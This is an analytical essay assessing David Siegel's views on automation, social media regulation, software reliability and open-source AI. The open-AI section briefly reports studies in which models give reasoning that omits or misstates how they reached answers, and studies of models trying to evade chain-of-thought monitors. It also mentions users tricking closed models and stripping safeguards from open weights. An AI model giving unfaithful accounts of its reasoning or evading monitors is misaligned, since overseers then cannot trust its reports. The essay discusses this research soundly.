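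It is less clear whether the pattern will last. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) reported that some economists, including Autor, had come to expect automation to create "relatively well-remunerated, middle-skill" jobs. Others doubt that technology caused most of the harm. The Economic Policy Institute's *Ignoring Cheap Ways to Boost Middle-Class Living Standards* instead blames the cumulative effect of economic policy. Siegel was also too quick to call trade a "boogeyman". Autor, the economist he told officials to read, helped estimate that Chinese imports cost the United States at least two million jobs between 1999 and 2011.

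The op-ed also cited a 2013 Oxford study that found that almost half of American jobs could be computerized within "a decade or two". Thirteen years later, the country has about 20 million more jobs. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026), although hiring had stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, a tiny share of all layoffs. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out people who were never hired. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend, so Siegel was right that building things would still need people.

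Labor's share of income looks worse. Pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and 2026 may be the first full year below half since records began in 1929. Each percentage point is worth more than $300 billion a year, or roughly $1,900 per worker. The share has drifted down for decades, and nobody knows how much of the latest fall is due to AI. Still, nearly everyone has work while workers get a smaller share of what the economy produces. That is what Siegel described in 2021, not the mass job losses he feared in 2016.

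### Personalized news and a FINRA for social media

Siegel's complaint about social media is also about software that does the wrong thing very efficiently. In *Infinite personalization is making us dumber*, a February 2017 op-ed for Business Insider, he called personalization a powerful tool for "subliminal manipulation of thinking" and a cheap way to manufacture "truth" out of fiction. He thought it was pushing people toward more slanted and divided views.

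Suppose a feed has room for 20 of 1,000 available posts. The software estimates how likely a user is to click on each post and shows the 20 with the highest estimates. If she clicks on two angry stories about immigration, the software raises its estimates for similar stories and shows her five the next day. It collects clicks only on posts it has shown her, so its estimates may never reflect that she would have read a calmer article. Her neighbor, who started by clicking on different posts, sees a different selection.

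The mechanism is real, but its effect on opinions seems smaller than Siegel assumed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) describe switching thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 election. The users spent less time on the platforms but did not become measurably less polarized. But Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) found that moving hostile partisan posts down people's X feeds for ten days warmed their feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. Neither experiment can show how a decade of personalized feeds affects a whole country.

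In their February 2019 Wired article, Siegel and Reich took FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, as the model for a social media self-regulatory organization. FINRA is a private nonprofit, funded by its members, that oversees American brokerage firms. It writes rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. A broker that deals with the public generally has to belong, so expulsion means going out of business.

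A social media version might require each company to publish its content rules, let inspectors see how its ranking software behaves, and pay fines for breaking its own promises. This approach is attractive in the United States for constitutional reasons. Brookings' *A dispute resolution program for social media companies* calls proposals for agencies to order the removal of harmful posts "non-starters". Even an agency that only checked whether companies followed their own rules would have to examine decisions about speech, which invites partisan abuse. A private body supervised by an agency might avoid this problem. An op-ed in The Hill proposed a law to authorize such a body.

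Such a law would probably be necessary, because rivals who agree on common rules can break antitrust law. *Self-Supervision* (2023) cites a case from the early 1960s, when the US government forbade a plan by broadcasters to limit advertisements per hour because it was anticompetitive. But the worst sites will stay out if the law leaves membership voluntary, and if Congress makes it compulsory, the body starts to look like the government, so courts may hold it to the First Amendment after all.

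Critics of FINRA doubt that it is a good model even for brokers. Peirce argues in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* that FINRA isn't really self-regulation, and Burton (2017) calls it "largely unaccountable to the industry or to the public" in *Reforming FINRA*. RAND's *How Can Platforms Deal with Toxic Content?* (2023) points out that regulators trusted markets to police themselves before the 2008 crisis, when firms relied on risk algorithms they didn't understand. The ADL, an anti-hate group, says in *What will finally be tipping point against Facebook* that experience shows the tech sector can't be trusted to regulate itself, and accuses Facebook of undermining outside attempts to measure harm.

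Almost eight years later, there is still no industry-wide body. Facebook set up its own Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, but it can't bind Facebook's competitors. Some governments outside the United States have acted themselves. The European Union fined X €120 million in December 2025 under its Digital Services Act, and Australia barred children under 16 from major platforms the same month. According to an essay on Northeastern University's website, American policymakers "remain on the sidelines". That is slightly overstated, since Congress passed a law in 2025 requiring platforms to remove intimate images posted without consent. But it has passed nothing on how feeds rank the news.

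### Faulty software

In July 2019 Siegel wrote in the Financial Times that there was "no excuse for sloppy automation", and that a society trusting machines with life and death must insist on "new, tougher standards for their software". Two Boeing 737 Max airliners had crashed in the previous nine months, killing 346 people. A program on those planes pushed the nose down whenever a sensor indicated that it was too high. The program relied on one sensor at a time, so when that sensor failed, it kept pushing the nose down.

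Others drew similar conclusions. But MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Should We Do to Prevent Software From Failing?* warns that software flaws can be catastrophic even in industries with strict certification. Regulators had certified the 737 Max, for example. Tougher standards help only if someone independent checks the work. Warden (2026), in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, gives one reason independent checks are hard to arrange. The United States has about two million software engineers, many self-taught, compared with about 200,000 civil engineers, and starting to write code is much easier than building a dam.

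Siegel's own firm later became an example of the problem. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced that Two Sigma would pay $90 million in penalties for failures that included not addressing known vulnerabilities in its investment models. The firm had already repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts. InvestmentNews' *NYC advisors ignored vulnerabilities in models for four years, fined $90M* (2025) adds that Two Sigma had made departing employees state that they had filed no complaint with any government agency, which could deter whistleblowers. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

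The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (September 2025) describes a lawsuit alleging that modeler Jian Wu secretly changed at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023 so that they copied other models' forecasts. He allegedly told the firm that they were original and earned millions in bonuses. The release confirms the $165 million in harm and the repayment.

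Copying is harmful because a fund that combines forecasts relies on their errors being different. If two independent forecasts each have a typical error of 4%, the error of their average is 4%/√2, or about 2.8%. If one secretly copies the other, the error stays at 4%, but the system still sizes its bets for 2.8%, so clients end up with larger and more concentrated positions than anyone intended.

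According to the SEC, employees had recognized the weaknesses by March 2019, but the firm didn't deal with them until August 2023. So some Two Sigma employees already knew about them when Siegel attacked sloppy automation that July. The SEC charged the firm, not Siegel, and nothing in its announcements shows that he knew. No one's life depended on these models.

The case still strengthens his argument for tougher standards. Two Sigma had skilled engineers, plenty of money and a direct interest in models that worked, yet it left a known fault in place for four years. The case also casts some doubt on his plan to let social media companies police themselves, since they would have less reason to fix a feed that keeps people clicking.

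## His case for open AI and his reasons for funding research

Two Sigma keeps its models secret, so outsiders could not have found the faults in them. In his July 2026 essay in Fortune, Siegel argues that AI is becoming secret too, and that people have made this mistake before.

### The argument with Stallman

In the 1980s Stallman argued that source code should be free for anyone to use, study and improve, because a company that hides its code hides the knowledge in it. Siegel gave the standard reply, that software would advance only if companies controlled it. Stallman needed about two years to persuade him. Siegel writes that he had missed that software is a body of knowledge as well as a product, and that knowledge grows when people share it.

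Siegel's position differs somewhat from Stallman's. Stallman thinks users have a right to control the programs they run, even when a program with secret code works better, and he dislikes the term "open source" because it leaves out that moral claim. Siegel argues mostly from results, so his case depends on openness working as well for AI as it did for software.

Openness worked very well for software. Stallman wrote GCC, a program that translates human-written code into machine instructions, and thousands of people improved it. The GNU/Linux operating system now runs most of the internet. Siegel adds that a generation of engineers learned from open code. People warned at the time that attackers would exploit public code, but he says openness prevailed "decisively" because a worldwide community could find and fix the flaws.

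"Decisively" is a bit strong. In 2014 researchers reported Heartbleed, a flaw in an open-source encryption library that exposed about half a million websites. The faulty code had been public for two years, but hardly anyone was paid to maintain it. Making code public lets people check it but doesn't ensure that anyone will, which is a good argument for the funding Siegel wants.

He then applies the history to AI. The most advanced models are closed while the science is still young, and if most future research relies on them, a few companies will control much of scientific progress. He compares this to a few firms buying every library and quietly rewriting the books. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025) supports the claim that companies are withdrawing: it reports that Google DeepMind had introduced six-month embargoes on papers and that Meta had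 cut its basic research unit. (HAI is a university institute, so it has an interest in the conclusion.)

The library comparison goes too far, since scientists can publish what they discover with a closed model, just as biologists can publish what they see through a microscope whose design is a trade secret. The real harm is that nobody can repeat an experiment after a vendor changes or withdraws the model. Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026) describes how a Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, fully offline. A lab in the middle of a study with either model would have had to stop. The government made that decision, not Anthropic, but a model on the lab's own computers would have kept running.

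### "An explanation is not an audit"

Siegel warns doctors, engineers and judges that the owner of a closed model may have shaped its answers in ways outsiders can't see. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help, he writes, because these are "a plausible story assembled after the fact". If the answer is different next year, the user can't tell whether the world changed or the vendor changed the model.

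There is good evidence for part of this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum, another determined that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is the method children learn at school but not the one the model had used.

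Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which ought to be better evidence. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored answer A, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

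But Siegel overstates the point. Reasoning that comes before the answer isn't "after the fact", and a model can use a hint without needing to write anything down. But *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing on harder problems that forced them to work in writing. So written reasoning is often informative, though it isn't enough on its own for a diagnosis.

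The bigger problem is that openness doesn't provide the audit either. Lindsey's team had complete access to Claude's internals, but estimated that its method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Even in late 2026 nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so a doctor with the weights, code and training data still couldn't follow the computation behind a diagnosis.

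She could keep a copy of the model, which deals with Siegel's worry about next year. Her hospital could also run it on 1,000 old cases with known correct diagnoses and count the mistakes. Medicine already relies heavily on that sort of evidence. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But a hospital can run the same test on a closed model if the vendor agrees not to change that version. A contract that fixes the version and allows independent testing would give many of the people Siegel has in mind most of what they need.

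### Magic numbers

Siegel complains that open-weight models give users "magic numbers" that they can run but can't explain. He says that for almost all his arguments, the training data and the code used to build a model matter more than the code that runs it. Their makers also don't promise to release their next model.

James Landay, who directs Stanford HAI, makes the same distinction and calls releasing only the weights "open distribution". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. But Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists several projects that release weights, data and code, including Marin, a language model project at Siegel's nonprofit, Open Athena.

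Marin shows what the extra openness provides. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes the tests before Marin's largest training run. Some of them varied the learning rate, which controls how far the software adjusts the model after each batch of text. In a small trial model, the largest jolt in one part of the training was about 6 times the typical size. Raising the rate for that part by 20% increased the largest jolt to about 60 times the typical size, and raising it by 40% increased it to about 700 times. The team changed its method as a result. Someone who downloaded only the finished weights would never learn this, and might waste a lot of computing time rediscovering it. Siegel's textbook argument holds up well in this case.

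Open data also helps because people can search it, even though nobody could read it all. Marin's largest model trained on 18 trillion tokens, or word pieces, which would take a person about 100,000 years to read without sleep. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word. In 2023 the Stanford researcher David Thiel searched LAION-5B, a public list of image links that developers had used to train image generators, and found links to more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse. The group behind the list withdrew it and later published a cleaned version. Outsiders can't run that search on a closed company's data. Fixing the list in public had limits, though, because the group couldn't recall copies of the old list or the models that people had trained on it.

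Siegel doesn't mention the most practical obstacle, which is that training data mostly belongs to other people. Much of it is under copyright, and some contains personal details, so the Open Source Initiative accepts a detailed description when a developer can't legally share the data. A hospital that trained a model on patient records, for example, could publish the code but not the records.

### The danger objection

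Critics of open AI say that releasing a model gives people a capability that a research paper would only describe. Siegel accepts this difference but replies that published science could also help the wrong people, "yet we don't respond by classifying physics". Instead, he says, society monitors, sets rules and keeps the underlying science open. He adds that closed models leak, that users trick them into breaking their rules, and that it is dangerous to let a few firms decide what everyone else may build. He says the important question is whether an open model adds meaningful risk beyond what is already available.

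The United States does classify some physics. Since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design has been secret from the moment someone thinks of it, and American physicists had already begun withholding papers on fission in 1940. Most physics stayed open. Many critics of open AI want roughly the same arrangement, with nearly all models free to download and a few exceptions, so the analogy with physics supports their position at least as much as Siegel's.

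His comparison with software security has a similar flaw. When someone finds a hole in an open-source web server, the developers publish a patch, and the server's owners install it to protect themselves. A person who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install a safer version, and nobody can take the old one away from him. Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open-weight models itself, calls release "irreversible" in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Khawam (2026) likewise writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), by a large panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says open weights benefit research and people with few resources. It also warns that users can remove the safeguards more easily and that misuse is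 harder to trace.

Closed models do have the weaknesses Siegel lists, but a company that discovers a trick can block it and ban the account that used it. The best-known leak, in 2023, was of Meta's LLaMA, which Meta was already giving to researchers on request.

The remaining part of his reply, on marginal risk, is the strongest. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a test of this risk. In 2025, OpenAI trained versions of its open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might, and compared them with existing models. The trained versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger level. A company testing its own product isn't ideal, but the method produces a result that people can debate, unlike general fears or reassurance.

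The trouble is that the baseline moves. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the danger by less than 10% over what people can already download. Ten developers in a row each release a model that raises it by 9%:

1.09¹⁰ ≈ 2.4

Every model passes, and the danger has more than doubled. The regulator could avoid this by comparing each release with the models available on a fixed date, but it would eventually block models that add nothing new. Someone must also decide whether dangerous knowledge in a closed model counts as "already available" if the model usually refuses requests for it. Epoch AI, cited by Mozilla, estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, so these questions come up quickly. Siegel doesn't say in his essay who should measure the added risk or how much is too much.

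His own nonprofit's models pass his test easily for now. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, puts Marin's October release, Snowball, nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, so anyone looking for a dangerous model would download a different one. That defense weakens as Marin approaches the frontier, which is its goal.

### Who would pay for it

Siegel wants money from companies and donors, government grants of computing time for open researchers, and "a simple rule that AI built with public money is open by default". He concedes that the largest models may still be built by giant companies, but thinks much of what the world needs doesn't require models that large.

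He also writes that open-source AI has no champion, which isn't true. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed about $152 million to Ai2, a Seattle nonprofit, for fully open models, and Ai2's new computing cluster is now running. Mozilla points to a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* similarly calls for American investment. More than 20 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against restrictions on open weights, though Siegel considers that kind of openness inadequate. He would have been right to say that the champions are small, since Ai2's $152 million is tiny beside the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that technology companies spend on data centers.

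Marin gives an idea of the gap. Its largest model has 535 billion learned numbers, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic needed to train a model is six operations per number used, per token:

6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about eight times as much computing power to train. Better methods now get more out of each operation, so Marin's model may well beat GPT-4, but a project with this much computing power is not competing with the leading companies of 2026.

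The cost also weakens the parallel with GCC. A volunteer could improve GCC on a university computer in an evening, but can't lend a project hundreds of the latest chips for three months. Feuer writes that Snowball was the first Marin model to receive substantial contributions from researchers outside Open Athena and Stanford, two years after the project began. Siegel may still be right that smaller models are often enough. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a DNA model with about a billion parameters that is competitive with one 40 times larger and took almost 2,000 times less computing to train. This result supports his view, though the comparison is Open Athena's own.

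"Open by default" seems sensible for most publicly funded work. But it needs exceptions for patient records and perhaps for dangerous models, and Siegel doesn't say who would grant them.

### What he funds

Siegel Family Endowment says its purpose is to understand how technology shapes society and how society can shape technology. It focuses on learning, work and infrastructure. Its staff call their method "inquiry-driven", meaning that they start from a question and make grants partly to find the answer. A 2026 white paper describes what they learned from a decade of working this way, including where they struggled. The staff trace the approach to Siegel's scientific training, but most of the wording used to describe it is theirs.

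Siegel gave his own reasons for funding research in *Intelligence at its core*, an MIT profile from soon after the 2018 launch of the Quest for Intelligence, MIT's program to study intelligence in brains and machines. He said he wanted to help the world prepare for a more "technologically dependent" future. Although he is a critic of hype, he called AI one of the biggest transformations in the history of civilization, years before ChatGPT came out.

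The grants fit his worry about work. According to MIT News, recipients include Khan Academy; the Scratch Foundation, which supports a programming language for children; and Pursuit, which trains low-income adults for technology jobs. The endowment is also one of ten foundations behind Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year effort to give the public more say over AI. The $500 million is a joint total, so it doesn't show Siegel's share.

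Open Athena has a more specific purpose. When the British research agency ARIA chose it as a partner in September 2026, Open Athena (2026) quoted Siegel as saying that a lack of "compute or engineering power" shouldn't limit scientific breakthroughs, and that releasing the tools openly would let every lab in the UK build on them. Press offices often write such quotations, but this one matches his essay. Jesse Rusak, one of his engineers, who works on a model of the ocean, described the same problem to Bushwick (2026) in *Meet our team*. He said the university labs he approached had too little money, couldn't get the chips they needed and didn't value software engineering. At most of them he would have been the only software engineer.

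Marin is one project that Siegel funds for this reason. David Hall and Percy Liang started it at Stanford in 2024 with donated chips and one full-time employee. Hall (2026) writes in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that one person couldn't look after a large training run that kept going wrong. Open Athena took on the project, and with support from Siegel and others the staff grew to ten. Nvidia head Jensen Huang and his wife Lori provided the chips for the largest run through their foundation. Open Athena doesn't give the value of the gift, but at an assumed $4 per chip per hour, 80 days on 768 chips would cost about $6 million. Nvidia sells the chips that open-model developers need, so generosity may not be the only motive. The run finished in November, and the team had published its plans, code and a forecast of the result in advance.

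Siegel's gifts to MIT are the least tied to practical uses. In the earlier profile, he called the breakthroughs in deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, "phenomenal", but said he wanted other lines of research funded too. He later made a larger commitment, which MIT calls a "major gift" without giving an amount, and MIT renamed the program the MIT Siegel Family Quest for Intelligence. Siegel said then that he didn't care whether the work had commercial applications, and that he hoped understanding the brain would improve both AI and people's own thinking.

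Most of the progress in AI since that first gift has come from larger models and more data, with little help from brain science. His hope that neuroscience would lead to better AI therefore looks less realistic than it did in 2018. But his reason for giving still makes sense, since companies have far more incentive to fund deep learning than the alternatives.

None of these three organizations describes preventing an AI catastrophe as its purpose, which is consistent with Siegel calling the comparison with nuclear weapons "very silly". Humanity AI includes security among its themes, but its main concern is who holds power over AI. Siegel's giving is relevant to catastrophic risk mostly because it supports open models, which safety researchers can examine and retrain. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data,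 which made the model much harder to turn to harmful use afterward than models with ordinary safeguards. That experiment requires controlling the data and training from scratch, which projects like Marin make easier. But anyone else with the same code could train a model with the dangerous text left in, and the main obstacle would be the price of the chips.
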